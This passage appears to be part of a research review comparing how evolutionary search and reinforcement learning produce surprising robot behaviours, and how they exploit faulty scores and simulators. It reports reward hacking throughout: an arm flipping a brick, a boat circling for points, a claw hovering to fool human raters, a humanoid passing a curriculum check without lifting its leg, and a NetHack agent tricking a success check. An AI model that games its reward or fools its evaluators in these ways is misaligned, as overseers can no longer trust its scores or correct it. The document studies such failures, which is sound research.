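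Lehman and colleagues classify both arm cases as "unintended debugging", alongside Sims's swimmers and Feldt's brake. They place others, such as a hexapod that walked on its elbows, among legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations. This grouping makes sense for showing how evolution exposes hidden faults and assumptions. But for deciding whether to keep a controller, it matters more whether the robot did the task, and by that standard there is a good case for counting both arm cases as valid surprises.

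### Robots that spun towards the light

In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) evolved controllers on physical robots, so simulator faults are not a concern. Eight robots, each 12 cm across, shared a 130 by 200 cm pen with a lamp in the middle and drew power from an electrified floor. A robot that reached the lamp gained virtual energy and then moved to a random place at the edge to start again. Robots with more energy broadcast their controller settings more often, and robots with less were more likely to accept a setting from a neighbour. The score was close to the task, since robots earned energy mainly by reaching the lamp.

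The controller received a single bit, which was 1 if the left light sensor detected more light than the right and 0 otherwise. It set each of the two wheel speeds to a constant, plus a second number when the bit was 1. Each of these four numbers was an integer from −8 to 7, so there were 16⁴ = 65,536 possible settings.

For comparison, the team designed a controller by hand, using a principle from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. This robot curved left when the left side was brighter and right otherwise, so it weaved towards the lamp in shallow bends. Many of the evolved robots instead kept turning in one direction, looping towards the lamp by tightening and widening the curve. A few drove backwards all the way to the lamp.

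Evolved robots reached the lamp more often than the hand-designed ones by the end of the 140-minute runs. Watson and colleagues report a probability of 0.935 that evolution outperformed their design, based on six runs of each. If that figure is one minus the p-value, then p is 0.065, slightly above the conventional 0.05 threshold. The experiment is good evidence that spinning was at least competitive, but weaker evidence that it was better.

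One reason for the spinning may be that there are so many ways to do it. The single bit allows a robot only two movements, one for when the left side is brighter and one for when it is not. Assuming that the wheels follow the calculated speeds exactly, one can count what each setting does:

- In 45,800 settings (70%), the robot turns in the same direction whichever side is brighter.
- In 6,580 settings (10%), it turns left when the left is brighter and right when it is not, as the hand-designed controller does.
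- In the remaining 13,156 settings (20%), it turns away from the brighter side or drives straight, or does not move, in at least one of the two cases.

Many settings in the 70% never bring the robot to the lamp, because it also has to change the size of its loop in the right way. Many in the 10% fail too, because the robot has to move forward and balance its left and right bends. The counts are therefore upper limits on the number of working solutions of each type. Still, many more settings produce looping, so a search that starts without a preference is likely to find a loop first.

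Looping may also have tolerated errors better. The robots did not read their light sensors often, so a fast swaggering robot could travel too far before detecting that the lamp was now on its other side, and it sometimes missed the lamp. The team had to run the hand-designed controller below the motors' top speed, but saw looping robots go faster. Looping probably tolerates hardware differences better too. If one motor is a little weak, a shallow bend to the left can turn into a straight line or a bend to the right, but a loop only becomes wider or tighter.

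In 2002, Watson and colleagues offered these explanations as hypotheses and added that the cause might be something more mundane in their choice of algorithm settings. In 2020, Lehman and colleagues, who included Watson, stated them more firmly. They said that analysis found spinning to occupy an extremely large part of the search space, and that spinning robots coped better with hardware differences and got stuck in corners less often.

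### Why a strong search finds errors

Feldt's overflow and Sims's collision bug were presumably rare in ordinary use of those simulators. The searches found these bugs because they tried a great many controllers and kept the ones with the highest measured scores, and a score can be high because the controller is good or because the measurement is wrong.

In a simple model, every candidate is equally good, and each measured score contains an independent error drawn from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average error is zero, but the search picks the candidate with the largest error. The chance that all n errors fall below x is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single error does. From this one can calculate the average size of the largest error. The last column of the table covers a different kind of error, a bug that one candidate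 in 100,000 triggers.

| Candidates tried | Average largest error | Chance that at least one triggers the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | over 99.99% |

Cheney and colleagues ran populations of 30 robots for 1,000 generations, and repeated this 35 times for each version of their experiment. Each version therefore took about a million evaluations, enough that a bug with a one-in-100,000 chance of occurring in each would be almost certain to appear.

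In practice, some candidates are better than others, so part of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is real. If true scores and errors both follow bell curves with the same spread, that part is about half. But if the spread of true scores is only a tenth that of the errors, as it might be late in a search when the candidates have become very similar, only about 1% of the lead is real. The search may then appear to be making progress when it is mostly selecting candidates whose errors raised their scores.

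The model assumes that candidates are independent, but evolved controllers inherit from their parents. A million related controllers therefore cover less variety than a million random ones, which makes some errors harder to find. But once a controller exploits an error, its descendants can enlarge it, for instance by twitching a little faster in each generation. The model also assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which real errors need not do. Feldt's overflow turned one of the worst possible landings into a perfect one, a far larger error than the table would suggest.

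The model also treats errors as random. If the error comes from a lucky starting position, the team can retest the winning controller from new positions, and on average the advantage disappears. A bug in the simulator gives the controller the same advantage every time, so repeating the test there only makes the false score look more reliable. To expose the bug, the team has to change the physics when it replays the controller.

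The calculation requires only a large number of candidates, an imperfect measurement and a rule that keeps the highest score. It does not depend on mutation, parents or generations, so an engineer who tried 1,000 equally good settings by hand and kept the highest-scoring one would, on average, select the same error of 3.2.

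## Looking for the same surprises in learned and programmed controllers

If any large search tends to exploit errors in its score and simulator, controllers trained by reinforcement learning should exploit them too, and many do. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2020 collection of evolutionary surprises, collects 26 cases from across machine learning, 16 of them new first-hand accounts. Like the earlier collection, it can show that a kind of surprise occurs but not how often.

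### Early exploits of a faulty score

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. When the arm earned a reward only for a finished stack, it learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. The team therefore added smaller rewards: 0.125 for having its fingers around the brick, and 0.25 for having the brick at least 3 cm above the table, which should be possible only if the arm is holding it. One version of the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick, so the arm collected the reward by flipping the brick over.

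*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the case differently, with the stacking task scored by the height of the brick's bottom face, which rises off the table when the brick turns over. If flipping earned only the 0.25 for a grasp, stacking still earned four times as much, and a better search might have moved on from flipping to stacking. If flipping satisfied the main score, a better search would only have found it sooner.

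In another failed version, the arm picked up the brick and never stacked it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Holding the brick for all 150 time steps would earn at most 37.5, while controllers that stacked reliably scored over 100. The arm was stuck on a poor solution because every small change lowered the score, not because it had found a high-scoring trick. Popov and colleagues also did without the intermediate rewards by starting trials at random points in a successful stacking sequence. The arm then learned from a simple reward for a finished stack.

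In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried to avoid writing a score by hand. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked closer to the goal, and the program learned a reward from their choices. One task was to grasp an object with a simulated claw. People saw the scene from a single camera, and the program learned to hover the claw between the camera and the object so that the claw appeared to be holding it. The team then added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

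The best-known case, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), is a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. The team assumed that the points would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could steer the boat in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program scored on average 20% more than human players, so the score alone would not have revealed the problem.

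Dharna and colleagues point out that the boat would probably not have circled if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had lacked a lagoon. An engineer who checks the scoring rule without studying the course can therefore miss the fault.

### Faulty scores in 2026

These early cases are now about ten years old. Learning algorithms have improved a great deal since then, but someone still has to turn the task into a number. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, gives several examples from a simulated humanoid, 1.91 m tall, trained with PPO. The robot earned a reward for matching a commanded speed. When the command was to stand still, this reward was

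exp(−v²/σ²)

where v is the speed at which the robot drifts and σ is 0.5 m/s. The curve is almost flat near zero, so a robot drifting at 0.2 m/s still received 85% of the full reward. Any small advantage of moving, such as easier balance, could outweigh the loss, and the robot crept forward whenever it should have stood still. Adding a penalty proportional to speed reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s.

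The same robot learned to walk over rough ground with its waist twisted to the 45° limit at every step. Bora had removed the penalty on waist movement, which came from a set-up for a robot that turns differently. The twisted robot earned a higher reward than the corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (2.8% against 5.3%), so the problem was not visible in the training statistics. The twist is harder to call an exploit than the creeping, because the robot did walk. It failed only if the task included facing forward, and nothing in the score required that.

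A third fault was in the test that decided when to make training harder. The robot was supposed to copy a motion in which it lifted one leg, and training moved on to a larger lift whenever the robot's average error across ten joints was below 0.25 radians. The robot kept both feet on the ground and passed every time. The lifting hip missed its target by 59°, or about 1.03 radians, but only for around 30% of the motion, so it added only 0.03 radians to the average over all ten joints and the whole motion. Bora later found that no controller could have balanced in the original pose, because the robot's centre of mass was 21 cm to the side of the supporting foot.

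Some teams now use a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text, to judge from camera images whether a robot is succeeding. This recreates the problem with the claw, except that a program judges the pictures. In an assembly task described in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the model's reward rose throughout training although the robot never completed the task. *RoboReward* (2026) tested a range of such models and found none that did well across tasks. A real robot learned better with the paper's own model than with a Google model, but not as well as with rewards given by people.

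*CriticHack* (2026) measured the side effects of these rewards. A controller learned to open a particular drawer using rewards from a visual model called Robometer. Its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but its rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the same controller trained on the simulator's own signal for task completion, only its success rate rose. The largest RoboReward model had the same fault as Robometer, and the effect also appeared on a physical robot.

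Most failed attempts make little progress and score low, but opening the wrong drawer looks like progress and scores higher. Training replaced the low-scoring failures with anything that scored better, including opening either the right drawer or the wrong one. This can happen even when successes score highest, and the cause here was not that the model scored the wrong drawer above the right one. A team that watched only the success rate would have approved the reward. It could have predicted the problem before training by scoring the untrained controller's attempts and checking whether any type of failure scored well above the rest.

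### Faulty simulators

The Open Ant is a 1.2 kg four-legged robot that comes with a simulated version. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) report in *The Open Ant* that early controllers earned high rewards in simulation by rapidly jittering the robot's feet, which moved the simulated robot forward but not the real one. This behaviour closely resembles that of the evolved soft robots that vibrated across the floor, and in both cases the fault was in how the simulator handled contact with the ground.

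Lupu and colleagues turned the exploit into a test that needs no training. They sent rapid motor commands to the simulated robot, watched whether it slid along the floor, and adjusted the softness and damping of the contacts until the sliding stopped. A team could run this test before its first search, whichever search method it planned to use.

Friction is the usual weak point for robot hands. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) describes grasping controllers that frequently exploit unrealistic friction in the simulator and then fail on hardware. The paper's remedy is to change the task so that the robot avoids the pre-grasp contacts that lead to the exploit. The paper describes a common problem in general terms, which is weaker evidence than a single documented case with a before-and-after test.

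Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which they attribute to a simulator bug. They do not say how the walker was trained, so it cannot count as a case for either method. Dharna and colleagues describe clearer cases from reinforcement learning in multi-agent games, such as hide-and-seek players that rode on top of boxes by pushing themselves through the air.

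### Valid surprises

Learned controllers also find good solutions that nobody demonstrated. *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) started with a large network that had learned from recordings of robot arms completing tasks successfully. In one simulated task, the arm had to move a can next to a pot, and every recording showed it grasping the can, lifting it and putting it down. After reinforcement learning, the arm pushed the can into place instead. The reward depended only on the can's final position, so pushing earned as much as grasping.

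The push completes the task and is valid unless the rules require a grasp. It may not have been unanticipated, though, because a panel making a forecast might well have listed pushing as an obvious way to move a can. The search also depended on what the network had already learned. Without any recordings for the task, the network never succeeded, so it received no rewards and learned nothing. With 1,000 recordings, reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 28.1% to 61.2%.

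*Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso* (2025) gives a stronger example. It describes a large soft robot that lifts boxes by wrapping its arms around them. When someone knocked a box out of its grip and pushed it elsewhere, the robot, running a learned controller, opened its arms, approached the box again and lifted it. Re-grasping was not part of the reward or of the hand-written sequence of movements that guided training. When that sequence controls the same robot on the same task, it never tries again after losing a box.

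Recovery from a mistake can also be a predictable result of the reward function. In *Robust Brachiation on a Life-Sized Dual-Arm Robot Using Waypoint-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated robot swings from bar to bar and tries again when it misses. The paper attributes the retries to a large penalty for falling and a large reward for each successful grasp. Anyone who had read those terms could have expected the retries, so they are useful but a weak example of surprising behaviour.

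Unplanned gaits appear under reinforcement learning too, including the six-legged robot that hopped under a reward that had made four-legged robots trot. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid that travelled without using its feet. Most versions of this task end the trial when the robot's torso drops below a set height. Batra and colleagues removed that limit and asked for a wide range of gaits, sorted by how long each foot touched the ground. They thought the robot could not travel without its feet touching the ground at all, but it immediately fell over and propelled itself on its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air.

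Dharna and colleagues compare Batra and colleagues' humanoid with an evolved hexapod that flipped onto its back and moved without its feet touching the ground. They take the similarity as evidence that evolution and reinforcement learning both routinely find such exploits. But Batra and colleagues combined PPO with a quality-diversity algorithm, so their humanoid is not a pure case of reinforcement learning. Both experiments also searched for gaits at every level of foot contact, including zero, and that alone could explain the resemblance.

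Odd gaits may be rare in commercial robots because companies train them out. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the company rewards its humanoid for imitating recorded human walking, which limits the gaits the controller can develop. A lack of odd gaits in such robots is therefore poor evidence that reinforcement learning would not find them.

### Rewards written by language models

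Since people make mistakes when they write rewards, several teams have handed the job to a language model. Ma and colleagues introduced the best-known system, Eureka, in 2023. It works in a loop:

1. GPT-4 reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, and writes several reward functions.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a controller with each one.
3. A separate fitness function measures how well each controller does the task.
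4. GPT-4 reads the training statistics and revises the most promising reward.

*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) reports that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. These numbers do not show whether Eureka reduces exploits. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) notes that they measure success with existing fitness functions. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) similarly criticises Eureka for being unable to define good performance itself. If the fitness function were the height of a brick's bottom face, Eureka would favour rewards that taught a robot arm to flip the brick.

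Eureka also adds a second layer of selection. It tries hundreds of reward functions, according to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026). Keeping the best of many rewards favours those whose scores are inflated by measurement errors, just as keeping the best of many controllers does. The paper also catalogues how such rewards go wrong and proposes checks for catching these failures.

The language model in Eureka receives only the mean, minimum and maximum of each part of the reward, with no view of the robot. If the reward counted a flipped brick as a grasp, these figures would suggest success. *RDA* (2026), short for Reward Design Agent, uses a vision-language model to inspect the robot's movements and diagnose failures. That could expose a flipped brick, although a vision-language model can also mistake an action on the wrong drawer for progress.

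More recent systems leave even more of the work to the model. *Agentic Robot Creation* ran a Eureka-style search in which GPT-6 Astra built the simulated task and the evaluator before writing any rewards. People don't have to supply a fitness function, but an error in the model's interpretation of the task can enter the simulation, the reward and the test meant to catch it.

A better reward may even lead a program to exploits that it would not find with a weaker one. The clearest evidence comes from the dungeon game NetHack, where Klissarov and colleagues (2024) used a language model's assessments of progress as a reward. According to Dharna and colleagues, the program was recorded as reaching the Oracle, a character that earlier methods often failed to reach, in 40% of games. It did this by eating a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which made monsters change appearance at random.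 When a monster next to the player looked like the Oracle, the game's success check accepted it. Earlier programs had not found this fault. The researchers speculated that the language model's guidance had led the program to explore more deeply and so reach rarer parts of the game.

To find out whether language models reduce exploits, a team would have to train controllers on human-written and model-written rewards for the same tasks, watch the results and count the exploits. *CriticHack* comes close to this design. It compares the reward from a model, Robometer, with a true completion signal, and the model's reward added an exploit. But this result may not carry over to Eureka, which writes code, whereas Robometer scores images.

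### Hand-written rules and planners

Hand-written rules have no score to exploit, but they can still produce unexpected results. *Exploiting Physical Constraints* (Maris and te Boekhorst, 1996) describes small robots programmed to turn away from obstacles as they moved among scattered cubes. Their sensors pointed to the sides, so a robot did not detect a cube directly ahead and pushed it along. When a side sensor detected another cube, the robot turned away and left the two cubes together. The cubes gradually collected into heaps, although the robots had not been programmed to build them.

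The heaps are a failure of obstacle avoidance, which the paper's subtitle calls "behavioral error", but a success as tidying. They came from the position of the sensors, and nothing in the robots rewarded making them. Adding a forward-facing sensor would probably stop the robots from making heaps, whereas an evolutionary algorithm that scored heap-making would search for another way to make them.

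Planners and trajectory optimisers are programs written by engineers, but they use a model of the physics to search for a sequence of movements that minimises an objective function. Mordatch, Todorov and Popović (2012), in *Discovery of Complex Behaviors Through Contact-Invariant Optimization*, gave animated characters simple goals and let the optimiser choose which parts of the body would touch what, and when. The characters got up from the ground, crawled and climbed without any recorded motions to copy. Nobody had specified these movements in detail, though people may still have expected them.

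A planner should be open to the same faults as the other searches, because its score and model can also be wrong. With the hexapod's distance score, for example, it would also score higher by toppling the robot forward at the end. It might not find this behaviour if its simplified physics left out falling, but that simplification would also cause errors.

### Specifying a behaviour or searching for one

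These cases are better divided into specifying a behaviour and searching for a better one than into evolution and learning. Both evolution and reinforcement learning have produced controllers that exploit faulty scores or jitter across a badly simulated floor, and both have found useful behaviour that nobody designed. The soft robot's hand-written sequence does what its authors specified and stops when the robot loses the box. In SimpleVLA-RL, the network imitated the grasps in its recordings until a reward-based search led it to do something else.

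Some systems do not fit the usual labels. Eureka uses an evolutionary search to find rewards for reinforcement learning, so a surprise in one of its controllers could come from the search or the learning. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), a language model writes the controller as ordinary code, tries it once, observes the result and rewrites it. The controller looks programmed, as Brooks's hexapod was, but trial and error produced it. To assess the controller's risks, an engineer should ask how many versions the system tried and how it chose between them.

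The robots that made heaps surprised people even though no search produced their controllers, which is an objection to the view that only search leads to surprises. They show that unexpected behaviour needs only parts whose combined effect is hard to foresee. Search matters more for exploits, because a hand-written controller can run into a simulator bug by accident, but only a search selects for controllers that benefit from it. The risk of exploits then depends on how much the designers leave open to the search. Figure's robot learns by reinforcement, but its imitation reward specifies much of the walk, which leaves less open.

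This undermines the claim that only evolution produces such surprises, but it does not show whether evolution produces them more often. The table lists documented cases for each method. "Not searched" means the search did not cover that entry, so it is not evidence that cases are rare.

| Cause | Evolution | Reinforcement learning | Hand-written rules | Planners and trajectory optimisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
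| Faulty score | Sims's creatures that fell over instead of walking | Flipped brick (Popov and colleagues); circling boat (OpenAI); creeping humanoid (Bora) | Does not apply without a score | Not searched |
| Faulty simulator | Soft robots that vibrated across the floor | Jittering feet (Lupu and colleagues) | Not searched | Not searched |
| Valid surprise | Robots that looped towards a lamp | Re-grasping a lost box (*Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation*); pushing a can (*SimpleVLA-RL*) | Cubes gathered into heaps, if tidying counts as the task | Characters that got up and climbed, though it is unclear whether this surprised anyone |

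## Where the two kinds of search differ

Testing whether evolution produces surprises more often than reinforcement learning does requires identifying the features of each method that could affect the result, then varying one while holding the rest fixed. Starting with two similar methods makes this easiest, which is why Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods*, chose an evolution strategy and PPO. Both estimate a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the parameters raise the score fastest, and take a step in that direction. Many evolutionary algorithms, including the one that bred gaits for the Mantis hexapod, don't use a gradient.

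### The two objectives

The evolution strategy comes from Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. It does not maximise the score of a single controller. It maximises the average score of a cloud of slightly altered copies:

J(w) = E[F(w + σε)]

- w is the list of the controller's parameters, such as the hexapod's 54 wave settings or a network's weights.
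- F is the total score from one episode, such as a 20-second walk.
- ε is a list of random numbers, one per parameter, each drawn from the standard normal distribution.
- σ is the size of the noise.
- E is the average over all possible draws of ε.

The program cannot calculate this average exactly, so it tests n altered copies and estimates the gradient from their scores:

∇J(w) ≈ (1/nσ) × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ)

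Here εᵢ is the noise added to copy i, and Fᵢ is that copy's score. The program then adds α times this estimate to w, where α is the learning rate. Suppose one hip swings by 20° and σ is 2°. Two copies with ε = 1 and ε = −1 swing by 22° and 18° and walk 4.2 m and 3.8 m. The estimate is (4.2 − 3.8)/(2 × 2) = 0.1 m per degree, so the program widens the swing. It uses the same two walks to estimate the effect of every other parameter, so each estimate is noisy and the program needs many copies.

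PPO works with single actions. In the version that Schulman and colleagues found to work best, each update increases

L(w) = E[min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − c, 1 + c) Aₜ)]

where ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ; w) / π(aₜ | sₜ; w′).

- sₜ is the robot's situation at time step t, and aₜ is the command it gave.
- π(aₜ | sₜ; w) is the probability of giving that command in that situation with weights w. For continuous commands it is a probability density.
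- w′ is the set of weights the robot used while collecting the data, so ρₜ is 1 when the update begins.
- Aₜ is the estimated advantage, or how much better the action did than expected.
- clip(ρₜ, 1 − c, 1 + c) moves ρₜ to the nearest value in that range. The best-performing c was 0.2.
- min takes the smaller of the two quantities, and E is the average over the recorded time steps.

If an action has an advantage of 1, making it more probable can raise this term from 1 to at most 1.2. If the advantage is −1, making the action less probable can raise the term from −1 to at most −0.8. But the penalty for making that action more probable has no limit. If an update has made it 1.5 times as probable, the term is −1.5, and reversing the update would still raise the term.

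At the start of an update, the limit has no effect, and the gradient is calculated by multiplying each action's advantage by the direction that makes that action more probable, then averaging the results. The evolution strategy does the same calculation with each copy's score and the direction towards that copy. Both methods try random variations and move towards those that did well.

### Where the noise enters

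The evolution strategy adds noise to the controller's parameters once per episode, while PPO adds new noise to the actions at every time step. In a 20-second walk by a hexapod with 18 motors, each receiving 50 commands a second, PPO adds 18,000 random values to the commands. The evolution strategy adds 54 to the parameters of the sine-wave controller, and these stay the same for the whole walk.

This affects which gaits each search tries. An altered copy with one hip set too far forward walks that way for the full 20 seconds, so the search evaluates a consistently different gait. PPO's nudges mostly cancel out. If they are independent, the average nudge to a joint over 1,000 steps is typically about 3% of the size of a single nudge, and the robot performs a shaky version of the gait it already has. PPO can still reach a very different gait, but usually through many updates.

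This may explain one of the few direct reports of a difference in gaits. Salimans and colleagues found that their evolution strategy taught a simulated humanoid a wide variety of gaits, including walking sideways and backwards. They never observed such gaits with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the forerunner of PPO, and suggest that the two methods explore in qualitatively different ways. They do not give the number of runs this observation is based on or a procedure for classifying gaits, so it does not show that TRPO cannot produce these gaits, or even that it very rarely does.

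Evolution and learning do not always differ in where they add noise. Suppose a reinforcement learner's only action in each episode is to choose all 54 wave settings before the walk begins. If it draws them from a normal distribution centred on w with fixed spread σ, the basic policy gradient is exactly the evolution strategy's estimate. Other learners add noise to their parameters but otherwise train normally, and Milano and Nolfi cite two examples. An evolution strategy can also add noise to actions, although Milano and Nolfi found that it tolerated only small amounts.

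### Broad and narrow peaks

Averaging over noise also changes which controllers count as good. For example, a controller with a single parameter might score 10 if the parameter is within 0.1 of one value, 8 if it is within 1 of another value far away, and zero everywhere else. A search based only on the score at the exact setting would rank the narrow peak higher.

An evolution strategy with σ = 0.5 instead rates each peak by the average score of randomly altered copies. At the centre of the narrow peak, only 15.9% of copies stay within 0.1, so the average is 10 × 0.159, or about 1.6. At the centre of the broad peak, 95.4% stay within 1, so the average is 8 × 0.954, or about 7.6, nearly five times as high.

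The preference depends on the size of the noise. With σ = 0.05, the narrow peak is worth 9.5 and the broad one 8. The two are equal when σ is about 0.078. *SMC-ES* (2026), on evolution strategies for control, notes that the averaged score approaches the original one as the noise shrinks. The number of parameters also matters. If all 54 of the hexapod's settings had to stay within 1 of their best values, with σ at 0.5, only 8% of copies would meet that condition, and the broad peak would be worth about 0.65.

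The search may not reach the broad peak, even though that peak has the higher average. Both methods move in small steps, so a search that starts on the narrow peak may stay there if its altered copies never reach the broad one. But the broad peak is ten times as wide, so a random starting point is more likely to fall on it.

PPO also averages over noise, but the noise is in the commands rather than the weights. It therefore favours gaits that still work when each command is slightly wrong, and these may not be the gaits that tolerate changes to the weights. PPO's noise also usually shrinks during training, whereas the noise in the evolution strategy that Milano and Nolfi tested stays constant. By the end of training, PPO may be able to use a movement that requires precise commands, if it has not already settled on a different one.

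### Shaking the weights of trained walkers

Lehman, Chen and colleagues tested the preference for broad peaks in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017). They trained simulated humanoids to walk with an evolution strategy, with TRPO and with a genetic algorithm, which selects and mutates individual controllers without averaging over a cloud. All three used the same form of network, with about 167,000 weights. They then added random noise to the trained weights and divided the median score of the altered copies by the score of the original.

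Walkers trained by the evolution strategy kept a significantly larger share of their score than those trained by either of the other methods (p < 0.01). Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, attribute this kind of robustness to the strategy's objective, which is to optimise the average of its whole population. The genetic algorithm is also a form of evolution but did worse, which supports that explanation and suggests that the robustness comes from averaging over parameter noise and not from evolution in general.

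The test favoured the evolution strategy because it had trained under the same kind of noise the team later applied. A fixed amount of noise can also disturb a network with small weights more than one with large weights, so the result depends partly on the scale of the weights each method produces. The team measured how much the noise lowered the score, but not whether the methods produced different gaits or whether anyone found those gaits surprising.

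A frozen controller on a real robot faces worn motors and slippery floors, but its weights do not normally change at random. There is a theoretical link between robustness to these two kinds of change. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adapts a proof that, under certain assumptions, a controller whose score is insensitive to small changes in its parameters also tolerates changes in its actions. This result applies more directly to small errors in the motor commands than to a change in the floor.

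### Which exploits parameter noise might prevent

An exploit that requires precise settings is a narrow peak, so parameter noise might steer a search away from it. The most direct evidence comes from language models. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with about seven billion parameters to give short answers, scoring only their length. They compared an evolution strategy with GRPO, a relative of PPO that replaces the critic with a comparison between several answers to the same question. With little or no penalty for departing from the original model, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. The evolution strategy had no such penalty and reached similar scores without producing these strings.

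Each setting had only four runs, and a stronger penalty stopped the exploit under GRPO too. Qiu and colleagues suggest that parameter noise explains the difference, but say that direct evidence is still lacking.

Even if they are right, the protection would not extend to broad exploits. Sims's tall creatures probably scored well across many body shapes and controller settings, because almost any tall, unbalanced body falls over. Parameter noise would do little to steer the search away from them and might even favour them over a delicate walk. The collision bug is more likely to be a narrow peak, because it required two corners to touch in a certain way. A team could check how broad an exploit is by randomly altering the parameters of a saved example and counting how many of the altered copies still perform it.

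A learner can also be designed to look for broad peaks. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) cites work by Lee and Yoon in which reinforcement learning with a flatter reward produced controllers that coped better with changed actions, sensor readings and rewards. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a link between rewarding randomness in the actions and flatter solutions. Comparing an evolution strategy with plain PPO would therefore leave out learners that also look for broad peaks.

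### Total score and step-by-step credit

An evolution strategy uses only the total score of an episode, so it makes no difference whether the robot earned it in the first second or the last. PPO gives credit to individual actions through the advantage, which Schulman and colleagues calculate as follows:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

where δₜ = Rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

Rₜ is the reward at step t, and V(sₜ) is the critic's prediction of the reward still to come. The difference δₜ is positive when a step turns out better than predicted. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. λ sets how much the estimate relies on later steps instead of the critic's immediate prediction.

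The discount can change what the robot learns. With 50 steps a second and γ = 0.99, a reward one second away counts for 61% of its value, and a reward five seconds away counts for 8%. Suppose a hexapod could walk further by first spending five seconds shuffling into a better stance. The evolution strategy counts the extra distance in full, but PPO counts little of it unless the team raises γ. A higher γ also lets more of the later noise into the estimate. Salimans and colleagues calculate that without discounting or a critic, the variance of a basic policy gradient grows almost in proportion to the number of time steps, while the corresponding part of the evolution strategy's variance does not depend on that number.

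Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, derived upper limits on how many episodes each kind of search might need. Under their assumptions, the limit for noise in the parameters grows with the square of the number of parameters, while the limit for noise in the actions grows with the square of the number of motor commands and the fourth power of the episode's length. In their experiments on simulated control tasks, parameter noise did better as episodes became longer, which broadly agrees with these limits.

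These limits apply to the effort needed to reach a point where the gradient is nearly zero, and the gait at that point may be poor. A problem can also be easier than its number of parameters suggests. Salimans and colleagues point out that copying every input to a simple model doubles its parameters without making the problem harder. Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 altered copies per step to train models with billions of parameters, although those models had already learned a great deal.

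Using the total score does not help when every attempt scores zero. If the brick-stacking arm earned a reward only for a finished stack, nearly all the altered copies of an untrained controller would score zero, and the evolution strategy would have no basis for improving it. Smaller rewards along the way may affect the two methods differently. Milano and Nolfi found that a bonus for staying upright helped PPO learn some walking tasks but led their evolution strategy to produce robots that stood still. A comparison can therefore favour one method even when both use the same reward function.

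Control frequency matters for the same reason. Doubling the number of commands per second doubles the number of actions to which PPO must assign credit and shortens the time covered by a given γ. It does not change the number of parameters the evolution strategy perturbs.

### Populations, encodings and bodies

Evolutionary search does not require a large population or an exchange of genes. The simplest evolution strategy, as Majid and colleagues describe it, has one parent and one child per generation and keeps whichever scores higher. In the version used by Salimans and colleagues, the population consists of randomly altered copies of a single controller, and the program discards these copies after every step.

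A persistent population can hold both a tripod gait and a ripple gait, and may later improve the one that started out worse. A single PPO run trains only one network. But a team that trains 20 networks from different starting points and keeps the best is also selecting from a population, and should count all 20 when reporting how much it searched. Other methods combine the two kinds of search more closely. *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a framework by Khadka and Tumer that joins an evolutionary algorithm with reinforcement learning. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) creates a population of perturbed language models and uses their answers in a reinforcement-learning update.

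Whether parents survive alongside their children can affect exploits. If parents survive, a controller that scored well once by luck can stay at the top for many generations unless the program retests it. If only children survive, that controller disappears, though its descendants may remain.

Recombination can make large jumps that small mutations rarely make, but it works well only if the parts fit together. Suppose a leg swings at the start of the cycle in one good gait and halfway through in another. A child that averages its parents swings the leg a quarter of the way through, which may suit neither gait. A child that copies the timing of some legs from each parent could trip because its legs are out of step.

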